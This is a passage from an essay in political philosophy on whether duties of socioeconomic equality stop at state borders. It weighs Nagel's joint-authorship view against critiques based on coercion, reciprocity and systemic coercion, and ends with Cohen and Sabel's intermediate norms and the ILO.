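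By contrast, suppose Ontario passed a law barring people from Hamilton from taking jobs in Toronto. Ruth might lose much less than Inés. But Ontario would expect Ruth to respect the law as partly her own, and its legislators would have to explain to her why her opportunities should count for less than a Torontonian's. The Pomona College notes raise the same question about trade. A foreign farmer with willing customers in Canada may have to pay a tariff, while Canadian farmers sell freely and perhaps receive subsidies. On Nagel's view, she cannot demand equal treatment either.

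Nagel says that in extreme circumstances a state can violate human rights, or the universal duty to rescue people in need, by refusing someone entry. He mentions political asylum as a recognition of this. If Inés were fleeing a government that wanted to kill her, Canada could not justify sending her back by saying that its laws are not made in her name.

Miklosi notices that Nagel wavers on what Canada owes her. Sometimes he writes that it owes her no justification at all, and sometimes that respecting her pre-political rights is justification enough. Miklosi asks why, if Canada owes her even this limited justification, her will is not engaged as a citizen's is. Nagel could plausibly answer that anyone who uses force owes its target an explanation of why he has not violated her rights, just as a man who pushes past a stranger on a staircase may have to explain that he meant no harm and did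 none. He could add that owing this explanation does not make the two of them partners, and that only joint authorship requires an explanation of why one person has less than others.

### What people owe everyone

The rights that Canada must respect at the border are part of what Nagel calls a minimal humanitarian morality, which covers everyone in the world and does not depend on any shared institution. He derives it from people's ability to put themselves in each other's place. It does not require the engineer to adopt Inés's aims as his own. It requires him to pursue his aims in ways that leave her free to pursue hers, and to remove extreme threats to that freedom when he can do so without seriously sacrificing his own aims. Several duties follow:

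- Nobody may violate the basic rights of anyone else, for example by violence or enslavement.
- People must rescue others from immediate danger and extreme need, if the cost to themselves is not too great.
- States must not harm people in other countries. A state has a right to be left alone only on this condition.
- People must do what they can to protect foreigners from the worst violations of their rights by others. Charities and organisations such as Amnesty International do some of this work, but Nagel thinks that only international institutions with the support of states could do it on a large scale.
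- People must let others help themselves collectively, and to some extent enable them to do so.

The duty to let others help themselves explains why one country should normally respect another's independence. Rawls based this respect on the equal standing of peoples. Nagel thinks the human rights of a people's individual members are enough to justify it, so he does not treat the people as having moral claims of its own.

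Nagel argues that these duties are, statistically, light compared with the interests they protect. Everyone has a great interest in being safe from murder, and very few people will ever have to choose between dying and murdering someone. The duty can be very heavy in a particular case, since a person may not kill someone innocent even to save her own life. Nagel thinks rights give each person a protected status, and he does not justify them by adding up the benefits, as a utilitarian would.

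Equality also has a universal element, because everyone must give equal status to anyone with whom they share a state. If Inés became a Canadian citizen next year, the engineer would owe her everything he owes Ruth. Nagel concludes that the political conception excludes nobody in advance, and in this sense treats all people as moral equals. But Inés cannot become a citizen by her own efforts alone, because Canada decides whether to admit her, and Canadians who are reluctant to owe her equality would have a reason to refuse.

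Nagel answers the complaint that he divides humanity too crudely into citizens and everybody else by arguing that morality has many levels. In his view, people owe more to their friends and children than to fellow citizens, and more to fellow citizens than to foreigners. He denies that any one level is full moral concern, with the others falling short of it.

### The ruler who claims nobody's consent

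Since Nagel makes equality depend on governing in people's name, a government might owe its subjects less if it stopped claiming to rule in their name. A student and a professor in the Pomona College class wondered whether equality would matter less in a monarchy, where subjects are less responsible for the laws than citizens of a democracy are. Abizadeh goes further and calls Nagel's principle perverse, crediting the objection to the philosopher A. J. Julius, who published a critique of Nagel in 2006. Under this principle, a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by relying entirely on force and not claiming to answer to anyone, and the closer his rule came to slavery, the less anyone could criticise it as unjust.

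The table applies Nagel's two conditions, force and authorship, to four people.

| Person | Does someone rule or restrain her by force? | Does he claim to act in her name and expect her support? | What she can claim, according to Nagel's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, paying Canadian taxes | Yes | Yes | Basic rights, rescue and equality |
| Inés, stopped at the Canadian border | Yes | No | Basic rights and rescue |
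| A villager whom a warlord robs of grain every year | Yes | No | Basic rights and rescue |
| A subject of a colonial government | Yes | Yes, Nagel says, in a broad sense | Basic rights, rescue and equality |

Colonial subjects are in the table because the legal scholar Robert Post asked Nagel whether a regime that outsiders impose, such as a colonial government or the Allied occupation of Germany and Japan after the Second World War, owes its subjects justice. Nagel answers that it does, leaving aside whether colonial rule is unjust in itself. He argues that a colonial government that claims political authority does not claim to rule by force alone. It provides a legal system, expects its subjects to support that system, and purports to serve their interests, although they have no part in making the laws. In some sense, therefore, it rules in their name.

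Abizadeh doubts that colonial governments intended to serve the colonised, but he thinks his objection does not depend on this. However broadly Nagel interprets "in their name", the phrase must exclude some cases of pure force. Otherwise the condition would add nothing to coercion, and Canada, which coerces foreigners at its border, would owe them equality too. But a ruler in one of the excluded cases would then owe his subjects no equality, precisely because he did not bother to justify his rule.

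Nagel has some defence against this. He can still condemn the warlord for robbery and enslavement, which violate the villager's basic rights and which he would regard as worse wrongs than an unfair tax system. But on his view, she cannot also complain that the warlord treats her unfairly by taking more grain from her than from his cousins. Whether this is a serious gap depends on how one judges a kidnapper who feeds one hostage better than another. Some people will think fairness hardly matters when he has no right to hold either of them. Others will think he commits a further wrong against the hungrier hostage, and they should agree with Abizadeh.

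Nearly all rulers claim authority. Dictators hold sham elections, publish constitutions and punish disobedience as a crime, all of which implies that people ought to obey. On Nagel's broad interpretation, such rulers owe their subjects equality and fail to give it, so the pure tyrant may be mostly hypothetical. But states do keep foreigners out by force, and by Nagel's test those people are in the same position as the warlord's victims, though most of them suffer much less.

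Julius's alternative avoids the sharp dividing line. The philosopher Chris Bertram summarised the difference in a comment on *Nagel's Atlas* (2005), a blog post by Harry about an earlier version of Julius's article. On Bertram's summary, Nagel holds that global justice would begin as soon as a world government existed, and not before, which Bertram found silly. Julius instead allows what people owe each other across borders to grow gradually as they develop common projects.

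### Responsibility for inequality

Nagel does not say exactly how joint authorship makes an inequality unjust. Miklosi offers an explanation, though he warns that it goes beyond what Nagel wrote. He starts from what he calls the responsibility thesis, that an inequality can be unjust only if some agent is morally responsible for it.

Suppose a hundred thousand Canadians start buying shirts from a cheaper factory, and the town around the old factory becomes poor. No buyer did anything wrong, and none could have foreseen the total effect. If only individuals can be responsible, nobody is responsible for the town's poverty, and by the responsibility thesis it is not unjust. But if the town is in Canada, the Canadian state is also an agent, and it could have retrained the workers or taxed the gains that others made. The state can be responsible for the result because it can consider its options,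 choose between them and carry out its choice, which a hundred thousand separate shoppers cannot do together. If the town is in Honduras, no such agent has authority over both the shoppers and the workers, so the inequality between them is not unjust, though there may be a humanitarian duty to help.

This explains why the state has to be centralised. Miklosi then explains why it has to act in people's name. A state that claims authority gives its citizens moral reasons to obey, which makes them share responsibility for what its laws do. On this account, a state owes a justification only to those who share this responsibility, and Honduran workers do not.

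Miklosi's main objection is that responsibility cannot make a harmless thing wrong. A town council is responsible for the colour of its park benches, but painting them green does nobody an injustice. Being responsible for a result means only that others may judge you by it, and whether they should blame you depends on whether the result is bad. If arbitrary inequality is harmless, a state does nothing wrong by producing it, even among its own citizens. If it is bad in itself, it is also bad between Ruth's country and Inés's.

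In the latter case, he adds, people could have a duty to create institutions able to correct the inequality even though no agent is to blame for it at present. Nagel accepts this kind of reasoning elsewhere, when he says that people in a state of nature must set up a state to protect basic rights. The parallel is not exact, because Nagel thinks people can refrain from violating each other's rights without any institutions. But he also thinks institutions are indispensable for rescuing people in desperate need around the world, and the duty to rescue them does not depend on anyone's being to blame for their situation.

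Mráz, whose thesis Miklosi supervised, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that Nagel's conditions cannot create a duty of equality. In his view, either the duty exists independently and people should fulfil it worldwide, or it has some other source, or it does not exist even among fellow citizens.

A defender of Nagel could reply with an example. If one child gets a bicycle for her birthday and a child in another family gets a book, nobody need object, because the inequality is not bad in itself. If the two are sisters, the same inequality may well be unfair, because their father owes them equal concern and has not treated them equally. Nagel's wording fits this interpretation, since he writes of "arbitrary inequalities in our treatment by the system" (quoted in the Pomona College notes). He also cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a government that demands obedience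 from its citizens must show them all equal concern.

This seems a good reply to Miklosi's dilemma, because an inequality that is neutral in itself can become unjust when it results from unequal treatment by someone who owes equal treatment. But then responsibility alone does not make the inequality unjust, and Nagel still has to explain why a state owes equal concern to its citizens and not to the foreigners it excludes. His explanation can only be that the state acts in its citizens' name.

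Miklosi thinks this phrase explains very little. It may mean that citizens can object to becoming accomplices in their state's wrongs, or to having to pay for putting those wrongs right. Either objection assumes that the state has done something wrong, so it cannot be what makes the inequality wrong. He gives the example of a company that causes serious harm to many people, including some of its own employees. The employees do not deserve compensation before the other victims just because they share responsibility for what the company did.

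The example is convincing about harm, but Nagel already accepts that states must not harm foreigners. Benefits are different, because someone who has never worked for the company has no complaint if it pays its staff a bonus and gives her nothing, while an employee it leaves out may have one. Nagel's argument does not settle whether Canada's treatment of Inés is more like a harm or more like a bonus she does not receive.

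### Whether the system of states needs the same justification

In his other objection, Miklosi grants Nagel that a state owes a justification only to people whom it expects to accept its rules, but he argues that this group includes foreigners. When Canada refuses to let Inés in, it claims a right to decide who enters, not just the power to keep her out. If she crosses the border secretly, Canadian officials will say that she broke the law, and many people will think she acted wrongly.

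Other governments accept Canada's right and claim the same right for themselves. Miklosi therefore follows the philosopher Thomas Christiano in treating border controls as parts of a single system of coercion that states divide among themselves. Under this system, everyone is expected to respect every state's borders. Miklosi concludes that, by Nagel's own test, everyone is entitled to a justification for the system, including its effects on how income and opportunity are distributed. Canada may not have to defend each visa decision to each applicant, but the system of states as a whole would have to meet some global standard of justice.

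One might defend Nagel by comparing Canada to a homeowner, but the comparison works against him. A homeowner believes that strangers ought to respect his property and stay out, but he does not owe them an equal share of the house, and Canada likewise asks Inés only to stay out. Strangers in the same country, however, have to respect the homeowner's rights because of a system of property law, and Nagel himself says that citizens must be able to justify such a system to everyone who lives under it. If states own their territory in a similar way, foreigners who have to respect that ownership would seem to be owed the same justification.

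Nagel has a better answer in the requirement of centralised rule. No authority decides for the system of states as the Canadian government decides for Canada. Miklosi's own reconstruction makes such an authority necessary for collective responsibility, so its defenders can say that nobody is responsible for the system's overall effects. But the argument then depends entirely on the lack of a world government, and what states expect of foreigners no longer matters to it. Nagel would then need a strong reason to deny that people have a duty to create a common authority (step 6), and he offers only the comparison with marriage and the claim that local states can protect basic rights well enough.

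## Other routes to the statist conclusion: coercion and reciprocity

People who find the idea of joint authorship obscure can still be statists. One argument for statism is based on the force a state uses on the people it governs, and another on what those people do for each other. Neither depends on whether a government claims to act in its subjects' name.

### Force and autonomy

*Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* (Blake, 2001) argues that a liberal can be impartial between all human beings and still care about relative shares only among people whom the same state coerces. Blake starts from the value of autonomy, as the philosopher Joseph Raz understood it. *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?* (Sangiovanni, 2016) explains that on this account a person leads an autonomous life if she can judge and choose for herself, has an adequate range of options, and is free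 from domination by others.

Coercion threatens autonomy because it takes options away from a person and subjects her to somebody else's will. Canada does this to Ruth when it makes her pay tax, and when it stops her from sleeping in an empty house that belongs to the engineer. But she could hardly plan her life without settled rules about property and contracts, and somebody has to enforce them. So liberals cannot ask the state to stop using force, but they can ask it to justify the force to each person it coerces. Abizadeh reconstructs the rest of the argument roughly as follows:

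1. If a state coerces someone on a continuing basis, it owes her a justification consistent with her autonomy.
2. It can give her this justification only if it is concerned with how her share compares with other people's.
3. So a state must have this concern for everyone it coerces on a continuing basis.
4. No state coerces foreigners on a continuing basis.
5. So no state need be concerned with how foreigners' shares compare with other people's.

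A concern for autonomy does not obviously require comparing what people have (step 2), since a person can have an adequate range of options while others have far more. Blake's answer concerns private law, which covers property, contracts and compensation for injuries. These rules help to determine who ends up with what, and the state could have enforced different ones. If Ruth has 12 units of income under the rules that Canada makes her obey, and would have 14 under others, Canada cannot justify forcing her to obey the current rules by saying that everyone needs some rules. On Sangiovanni's reading, Blake thinks the state must show the worse off that no alternative scheme would leave them better off, which is close to Rawls's difference principle.

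Ruth's complaint may still not be about autonomy. She may have all the options she needs to run her own life and object only that the rules are unfair. Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, connects inequality to autonomy more directly. People who have much less than others are vulnerable to domination, because those with more resources can shape their opportunities. This is a good reason to limit large gaps, but it hardly shows that Ruth's two missing units make her less free.

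On Blake's view, Inés still has some claim. According to Sangiovanni, Blake argues in his later book *Justice and Foreign Policy* that liberal states should try to secure a minimal level of autonomy for everyone in the world. They should help states that cannot provide it, support democracy where there is none, and avoid undermining it where it exists. But for Blake, a concern for equality still applies only within a coercive state. Caney, in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, shares Blake's commitment to autonomy but thinks egalitarian principles hold worldwide.

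### Whether justice needs coercion

Abizadeh accepts, for the sake of argument, that a state must be concerned with the relative shares of everyone it coerces. He points out that even if no state coerced foreigners, it would not follow that states may ignore foreigners' relative shares. Blake's argument makes coercion a sufficient condition for this concern, but the conclusion about foreigners requires it to be a necessary condition too. If an employer lets anyone with a broken leg stay at home, it does not follow that someone with pneumonia has to come to work. Even if Canada had never used force against a Honduran, Inés might have a claim to a fair share for some other reason.

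Blake replied to Abizadeh in private correspondence that nobody can plausibly explain why anything other than state coercion would create such a claim. This reply closes the gap only if every rival explanation fails. Cosmopolitans who appeal to coercion need no such reply because, as *A Brief for Pluralism* notes, they do not have to say that coercion is necessary.

Sangiovanni tries to show that the demands of equality do not depend on state coercion, with an example he first published in 2007. A terrorist attack disarms the police and army of a just state, and nobody can replace them for several years. Crime rises, but most people feel solidarity after the attack and go on obeying the law, and everybody knows this. The legislature still passes laws, people still make contracts and wills, and arbitrators settle disputes. Some rich citizens then propose to abolish steeply progressive taxes.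 They accept that everyone else would go on paying, but argue that nobody has to pay for equality any more because the state no longer coerces anyone. Sangiovanni thinks they are plainly wrong, because nothing has changed except the state's ability to force people.

Blake replied that such a society is very unlikely. Sangiovanni answers that an imaginary case can isolate one factor without being likely, and that most people already obey the law for reasons other than fear of punishment. Blake also replied that some coercion remains, because lawbreakers risk losing the protection of the legal system. Sangiovanni therefore changes the example so that nothing happens to people who stop paying.

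One might object that neighbours' disapproval still coerces rich people who don't pay their taxes. Sangiovanni thinks disapproval infringes autonomy only if it is excessive or pushes people towards wrongdoing. To show that complaints about unpaid taxes infringe autonomy, one would first have to show that the rich no longer owe the taxes, which is the point in dispute.

The example is convincing for a society that already has just institutions, but a defender of Blake could say that the rich still owe their taxes because the state coerced people for generations before the attack. The case for dropping coercion altogether is stronger if something else can explain why citizens owe each other equality.

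### A fair return for public goods

Sangiovanni's explanation is reciprocity. By obeying the law and paying taxes, the citizens and residents of any state, including the disarmed one, provide one another with goods that everybody needs to carry out a plan of life, above all protection from attack and a stable system of property. The engineer's salary depends on these goods as well as on his skill. He therefore owes a fair return to Ruth, who helps to provide them, but not to Inés, who does not.

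For example, suppose forty families maintain a dyke that keeps their valley fit for farming. The family with the best soil grows ten times as much as the family with the worst. It cannot claim that its harvest comes from its soil alone, because its fields would be under water if the other families stopped working on the dyke. A merchant from outside the valley who sells the families tools has a claim to a fair price, but apparently not to a share of the harvest. According to Abizadeh, Brian Barry doubted that trade amounts to social cooperation but likewise thought that duties of fair play arise when people provide public goods together.

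Coercion is not essential to the reciprocity theory. The families' claims on each other would be the same whether they worked on the dyke out of habit or under threat of a fine. Unlike Nagel's theory, it also doesn't require that people be unable to leave. Sangiovanni imagines that the poor in the disarmed state could emigrate to countries that would treat them no worse than the rich group's reforms would. He does not think this would entitle the rich to tell them to accept the reforms or leave. The theory also covers residents who are not citizens, so if Inés moved to Canada, worked there and paid taxes, she would have a claim to equality before she became a citizen.

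It is harder to say why a fair return should be an equal one. The family with the best soil also works on the dyke, so it could argue that it has already repaid its neighbours in kind. A defender of the reciprocity theory has to reply that the families are jointly responsible for everything the dyke makes possible, including the richer family's larger harvest. Many people will accept this about a valley that would otherwise be a lake, but it is less obvious about a country where some people would have done well under almost any laws.

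### People who cannot contribute

Suppose Ruth has a brother, Daniel, who suffered severe brain damage at birth. He cannot work, and he cannot understand what a law is. If people owe equality only to those who help to provide public goods, it seems nobody owes it to him. Abizadeh cites the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who raised this problem for theories that treat society as a scheme of mutual advantage. Rawls admitted that an adequate theory of justice cannot leave out people born with severe disabilities, and was not sure his own theory could deal with them.

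The reciprocity theory excludes fewer people than it may seem to, because someone who cannot earn a living may still help to sustain a state by obeying the law, voting and paying sales tax. But Daniel does none of these things. In Boston Review, Stuart White describes a possible rule for a minimum income, under which people share unconditionally with those who cannot help themselves and expect a contribution from those who can. This rule explains why Daniel owes nothing, but not why he has a claim of justice. If his claim rests on his needs, or on his equal worth as a human being, Inés can make the same claim.

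Barry's account suggests a better answer. He thought that duties of fair play also arise from schemes of mutual aid that work like insurance. Any parent might have a child like Daniel, so the people who keep the state running could owe each other protection against that risk. But then the engineer owes Daniel's parents rather than Daniel himself, and an orphan whose parents never contributed would still have no claim. Blake's theory avoids this difficulty because the state controls Daniel's life by force as much as anyone else's.

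Foreigners who do contribute pose a different problem for Sangiovanni's theory. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, accepts the moral part of the theory, that reciprocity creates duties of equality, but rejects its empirical part and argues for egalitarian duties that cross borders. Canadians rely on their allies for defence, and foreign courts protect the property of Canadian companies abroad. If these contributions count, people in other countries have some claim to a return. Sangiovanni could answer that they provide only a small part of what makes life in Canada possible. This may justify a smaller claim, but it does not justify denying the claim altogether.

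Abizadeh also objects to making existing cooperation a precondition of justice. Suppose two societies have no dealings with each other, but one poisons the other's lakes because it refuses to join any common scheme to control pollution. If only people who already provide public goods together can make demands of justice on each other, the polluting society escapes those demands by refusing to cooperate. Yet justice may itself require people to provide public goods. A statist would condemn the poisoning anyway, because states must not harm foreigners. The objection matters more when a rich country does no harm but declines to join a scheme that would benefit both sides.

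People who think that duties of equality stop at the border may still worry about inequality between countries. Maffettone (2014), in *Reciprocity, Equality and International Justice*, suggests that the real concern should be how this inequality affects poverty reduction and the shape of international institutions.

### Force at the border

Tan's *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries* describes a common way to defend global equality, which is to show that the accepted reasons for equality within a state also hold outside it. Blake's argument is open to this strategy because he wrongly claims that no state coerces foreigners on a continuing basis. Abizadeh points out that states use force every day to keep people like Inés from crossing their borders. If coercing people requires a state to be concerned with their relative shares, Canada must be concerned with Inés's.

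Blake had anticipated the objection. He granted that keeping people out is coercive, but he wrote in a footnote, which Abizadeh quotes, that each form of coercion "requires a distinct form of justification". He thought that only a state's coercion of its members raises questions of relative shares. Abizadeh asks what is special about this form of coercion and considers three answers.

One argument for limiting justice to a state's own people is that the state profoundly affects their lives. But border controls have profound effects too, which is why migrants sell everything they own and risk their lives to get past them. Another argument is that a state coerces its own people through law but leaves its treatment of foreigners largely to officials' discretion. Abizadeh finds this argument as perverse as Nagel's condition that the state must act in people's name, because it would let a state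 escape the demands of justice by coercing people lawlessly.

The most promising answer is that domestic law regulates who owns what and on what terms people work and trade, but border controls do this too. They determine whether Inés may compete for a job in Hamilton, and so affect her income and the wages of people already there. Abizadeh adds that combining the answers does not help, because each condition that Blake adds to coercion must also be necessary for justice, which makes the missing step in his argument harder to supply.

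Abizadeh makes a strong case that coercion at the border does not differ in kind from coercion within the state, but it still differs in extent. Canadian law governs almost everything Ruth does, from renting a flat to getting a divorce, while Canada's border closes one option to Inés. On Raz's view of autonomy, losing one option need not matter much to somebody who still has enough others. A statist could therefore say that Canada owes Inés a justification, but can give her one by making sure she has decent options elsewhere. Many people in her position lack such options, so even this version of statism would require rich countries to do much more than they do now.

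In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, Abizadeh (2010) argues that a state's border controls are democratically legitimate only if the foreigners subject to them have a right to take part in deciding on them. The political theorist David Miller rejects this, partly because he disagrees with Abizadeh about coercion and autonomy.

### Coercion without a coercer

Canada closes only one option to Inés, but nearly every other rich country also closes its border to her. No single government decided that she should have so few places to go. Valentini's theory is meant for cases like this. In her view, Blake and Nagel fetishize state coercion, which often remedies injustice rather than causing it.

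She distinguishes two kinds of coercion. In interactional coercion, one agent, either a person or an organised group such as a state, coerces another. It does so if it foreseeably and avoidably places more than trivial limits on the other's freedom, compared with what the other could have done without its intervention. The agent need not threaten anyone or intend the result. On this definition, a thief who secretly empties a house coerces the owner, just as a robber with a gun does. Eating the last biscuit at a tea break does not count, because the loss of freedom is trivial.

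Systemic coercion operates through a system of formal or informal rules that enough people support. The system is coercive if it foreseeably and avoidably limits some people's freedom more than trivially, compared with their freedom without it. Valentini's domestic example is a society in which no law discriminates against black people, but widespread prejudice leaves them with much worse schools and jobs. The state did not command this, and its laws may be needed to correct it. Everyone who supports the informal rules by following them is responsible. Those who cannot avoid taking part must help to put things right, but they are not to blame if they do what they reasonably can.

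Nagel called farm subsidies like those in the United States and the European Union indecent but not unjust. Valentini considers them an example of interactional coercion across borders, because rich governments can foresee that farmers in poor countries will have to sell below cost to compete, and could avoid causing this.

Her example of systemic coercion is tax competition. Suppose the companies in Honduras make 100 million dollars a year in profit, as do those in a neighbouring country, and each government taxes this at 30 per cent, collecting 30 million. If the neighbour cuts its rate to 20 per cent and all the companies move there, it collects 40 million and Honduras collects nothing. If Honduras then matches the cut and its companies return, each country collects 20 million. Both would be better off if they returned to 30 per cent together, but if either did so alone, its companies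 would leave. Real companies move less readily, but the pressure is similar. Both governments have less money for schools and hospitals, although neither has given the other an order.

On this account, the absence of a world state does not settle whether global socioeconomic justice exists. Valentini thinks statist principles, such as not interfering with just states and helping poor ones, govern how states treat one another, but cross-border rules and practices need principles of socioeconomic justice as well. She does not conclude that the world needs one government or that domestic principles must apply everywhere. New international institutions might limit tax competition, for example, or stricter rules might limit subsidies according to a country's level of development.

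Valentini defines coercion so broadly that almost any system of rules counts as coercive, since somebody would usually be freer under a different one. She accepts that a democracy coerces a man who would otherwise have been its dictator. She thinks this implication is harmless, because calling a system coercive means only that people may ask whether it is just, and a democracy can be justified.

Blake's later book has the opposite problem. According to Sangiovanni, Blake counts people as coerced in that book only if a proposal would leave them worse off than they morally ought to be. This makes it easier to say that much hard bargaining between countries is not coercion. But a murderer whom a just state imprisons is no worse off than he ought to be, so on this definition the state does not coerce him. The same seems true of someone who pays a just tax. A perfectly just state would then coerce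 almost nobody, and coercion could not explain why it owes its citizens equality. Valentini avoids this problem by comparing people's freedom with what it would otherwise have been, rather than with what it ought to be.

A statist could accept her definitions and still resist a global principle of equality. Tax competition may need a justification, but that justification might require only that every country be able to pay for decent schools and hospitals. Blake faces the same difficulty when he moves from justifying coercion to comparing people's shares. Valentini says that a just system must be compatible with the freedom of everyone it affects. She gives reasons to think that this requirement limits inequalities in bargaining power, but she does not claim to have worked out how much equality it demands.

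The table compares these theories with Nagel's.

| Theory | What triggers socioeconomic justice | Who has a claim | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint authorship | A state uses force on people and expects them to uphold its laws as their own | Everyone whom the state rules in this way | Subjects of a ruler who relies on force alone |
| State coercion | A state coerces people on a continuing basis through its legal system | Everyone under the same legal system | Would-be immigrants whom border guards stop by force |
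| Reciprocity | People provide each other with security, stable property and other collective goods | Citizens and residents who help to provide them | People like Daniel, who cannot contribute |
| Systemic coercion | A system of rules avoidably limits people's freedom | Everyone whom the system limits, in any country | A world economy that leaves nobody in need but makes some countries far richer than others |

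## Cohen and Sabel: duties between charity and equality

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) limit tariffs and subsidies and protect patents in nearly every country, so they affect what Inés can earn in Honduras and what she pays for medicine. Canada has accepted the same rules. If sharing an institution is enough to create duties of justice, she and the engineer seem to share one already. Nagel agrees that people around the world now stand in some legal and economic relation. He argues that this relation creates no duties of socioeconomic justice, because international organisations act for the states that set them up and not for individuals.

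Nagel goes through several types of organisation to show this. Member states control and pay for the World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which cannot force anyone to obey them. The North American Free Trade Agreement went further, since courts in Canada, Mexico and the United States had to enforce the decisions of its panels. Much other international governance takes place in informal networks of officials. His example is the Basel Committee, where representatives of thirteen central banks agreed on how much capital banks should hold, and each central bank then applied the standard under its own country's authority.

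In each of these cases, Inés is connected to the rules through the Honduran government. Each country's officials bargain on behalf of its people, and nobody is responsible for treating the people of all the countries fairly. The rules do not require "the kind of authorization by individuals" that would create such a responsibility (Nagel, quoted in Walton 2009, *Justice, Authority, and the World Order*).

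Nagel calls agreements between states "pure" contracts. A bargain between the engineer and a plumber in Toronto is subject to tax and property laws that citizens can change if the overall results are unfair, but treaties are not subject to anything similar. Strong countries might soften a treaty's terms out of concern for the poorest, but Nagel thinks it would still be a bargain between unequal parties, moderated by charity, and not a matter of justice.

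### A scale instead of a threshold

Nagel considers an objection to drawing the line so sharply. He shares American institutions with the worker in California who picks his lettuce and the one in New York who irons his shirts. He also shares the trade system with the Brazilian who grows his coffee and the Filipino worker who assembles his computer. The second relationship is weaker, but it too produces inequalities that nobody deserves. So perhaps duties of equality grow stronger as people's common institutions become deeper and more powerful.

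Suppose fellow citizens can justify an income gap of 16 between the richer and the poorer, but not one of 40 or 88. On a sliding scale, people who share only a trade system might have to justify a gap of 88 to each other, but not one of 40. As the trade system acquired more power, its members would have to justify smaller gaps too.

Nagel admits that the right answer is not at all clear, but he finds a sliding scale much less plausible than either the cosmopolitan view, which applies one standard to everybody, or his own, which applies one to fellow citizens and another to everyone else. He thinks people owe each other only the basic duties of humanity until something gives them a reason to be concerned with equality. On his view, they have that reason when they are joint authors of the laws a state imposes on them. Cooperation for mutual benefit is not enough, so he thinks the members of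 a trade system are only bargaining until they live under a common sovereign.

This argument would be strong if joint authorship were either wholly present or wholly absent, but it comes in degrees. Nagel counts colonial subjects, who have no vote, as authors of their laws in a broad sense. A Portuguese citizen helps elect a European Parliament that passes laws for Germans as well as for her. If the colonial subject's very thin authorship is enough for full equality, it is odd that the Portuguese citizen's part in European law creates no duty of equality at all between her and a German. Nagel could answer that the European Union has no force of its own, since it depends on national police and courts. That is true, but force also comes in degrees.

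Garcia (2013), in *Between Cosmopolis and Community*, also looks for a middle position, but starts from Aristotle, who thought that questions of fair distribution arise among people who "have a share in the constitution". In Aristotle's time, this meant the members of one city. Garcia argues that globalisation is creating the relevant relationships and institutions across borders, which gives global justice a basis it did not have before.

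### Strong and weak statism

The philosopher Joshua Cohen and the social theorist Charles Sabel published the best-known defence of duties between charity and equality. The Latin title of Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, asks whether there is no justice outside the state. They distinguish two positions that are easy to run together:

- **Strong statism:** people who do not share a state owe each other nothing beyond humanitarian duties.
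- **Weak statism:** people who do not share a state do not owe each other equality, but they may owe each other more than humanitarian duties.

Cohen and Sabel read Nagel as a strong statist, and they attack only strong statism. They object that he offers a choice between relieving severe need and treating people as equals, with nothing in between. Even if he is right that only a state can create duties of equality, other institutions might still create lesser ones. For example, a school may owe equal treatment to its own pupils but not to the children of the next village. If it also runs the only bus those children can take, it should still consider them when it changes the timetable.

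The complaint is slightly unfair, because Nagel's view of foreigners' claims includes more than relief. He thinks countries must not prop up unjust governments abroad. He also thinks humanity should temper the self-interest of states when they bargain, and that the best way to do this at present is to let poor countries use their lower labour costs to compete in world markets. But these duties concern what rich countries do to poor ones, and none of them entitles Inés to ask whether anybody considered her when writing the rules of trade.

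### What inclusion requires

Inclusion, the most important of the intermediate norms, requires those who make consequential rules to give some weight to the interests of everyone living under those rules, though not necessarily as much as they give to the interests of their own citizens. This means finding out how a rule will affect people, listening to them or their representatives, and giving reasons that take their interests into account.

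Suppose an international body has to choose how long a patent on a new painkiller lasts. A longer patent benefits the rich countries whose companies own it, and a shorter one benefits Hondurans, who would get cheap copies sooner. Nobody will fall into severe need under any of the rules, so humanitarian duties don't settle the choice. Assume the benefits can be measured in the same units. The last three columns show the total benefit when the interests of Hondurans count for nothing, half as much as other people's, and the same as other people's.

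| Patent | Benefit to rich countries | Benefit to Hondurans | Total at no weight | Total at half weight | Total at equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 95 | 40 | 95 | 115 | 135 |
| Short | 60 | 90 | 60 | 105 | 150 |

A body would choose the long patent if it ignored Hondurans, the medium patent if it gave their benefits half weight, and the short patent if it counted everybody equally. Adding up benefits is a simplification, since many egalitarians care about how shares compare and not about totals. But the example shows that a standard between ignoring Hondurans and counting them equally is possible, and that it can change the decision.

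It also shows that inclusion is a vague standard, since it leaves open how much weight foreigners' interests should have. Here this hardly matters, because the medium patent comes out best at any weight between one eighth and seven tenths. In other cases a small change in the weight would reverse the result, and the norm would then do little more than rule out ignoring people altogether. Even that would constrain governments that now negotiate only for their own citizens.

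### The International Labour Organization

Cohen and Sabel use the International Labour Organization (ILO) as one of their cases. Governments created it in 1919 as part of the settlement after the First World War. Supiot writes in *What International Social Justice in the Twenty-First Century?* that the preamble to its constitution still contains a declaration from the Treaty of Versailles that lasting peace must rest on social justice. Representatives of governments, employers and workers draw up its conventions on subjects such as forced labour and working hours.

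The ILO has little power to enforce them. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the organisation relies mostly on reports, technical help and public criticism. In 1998 its members declared that all of them must respect certain basic principles, including the abolition of forced labour and child labour, even if they had not ratified the relevant conventions. In 2000 the ILO asked its members to review their dealings with Myanmar because of forced labour there, a measure it had never taken before.

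The ILO is, however, almost the only global body that sets labour standards. Guzman (2003) notes that the WTO has no agreement on them, and that the only directly relevant provision in its main agreement on goods is an exception for the products of prison labour. In a 1996 declaration, WTO members called the ILO the competent body to set and deal with core labour standards. If the ILO neglects the garment workers of Honduras, no other global body is likely to write standards with them in mind.

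Countries can leave the ILO, as the United States did in 1977 before returning in 1980. For Honduras, leaving would achieve very little. Members need not ratify conventions they dislike, and trade agreements with richer countries often require Honduras to respect the ILO's basic principles anyway. It would mainly lose its say in writing ILO standards. Lowry reports that Cohen and Sabel think most states have no real option of staying out of bodies like the ILO and the WTO. This seems right for the ILO, though because a country that leaves still faces its standards, not because the ILO punishes countries for leaving.

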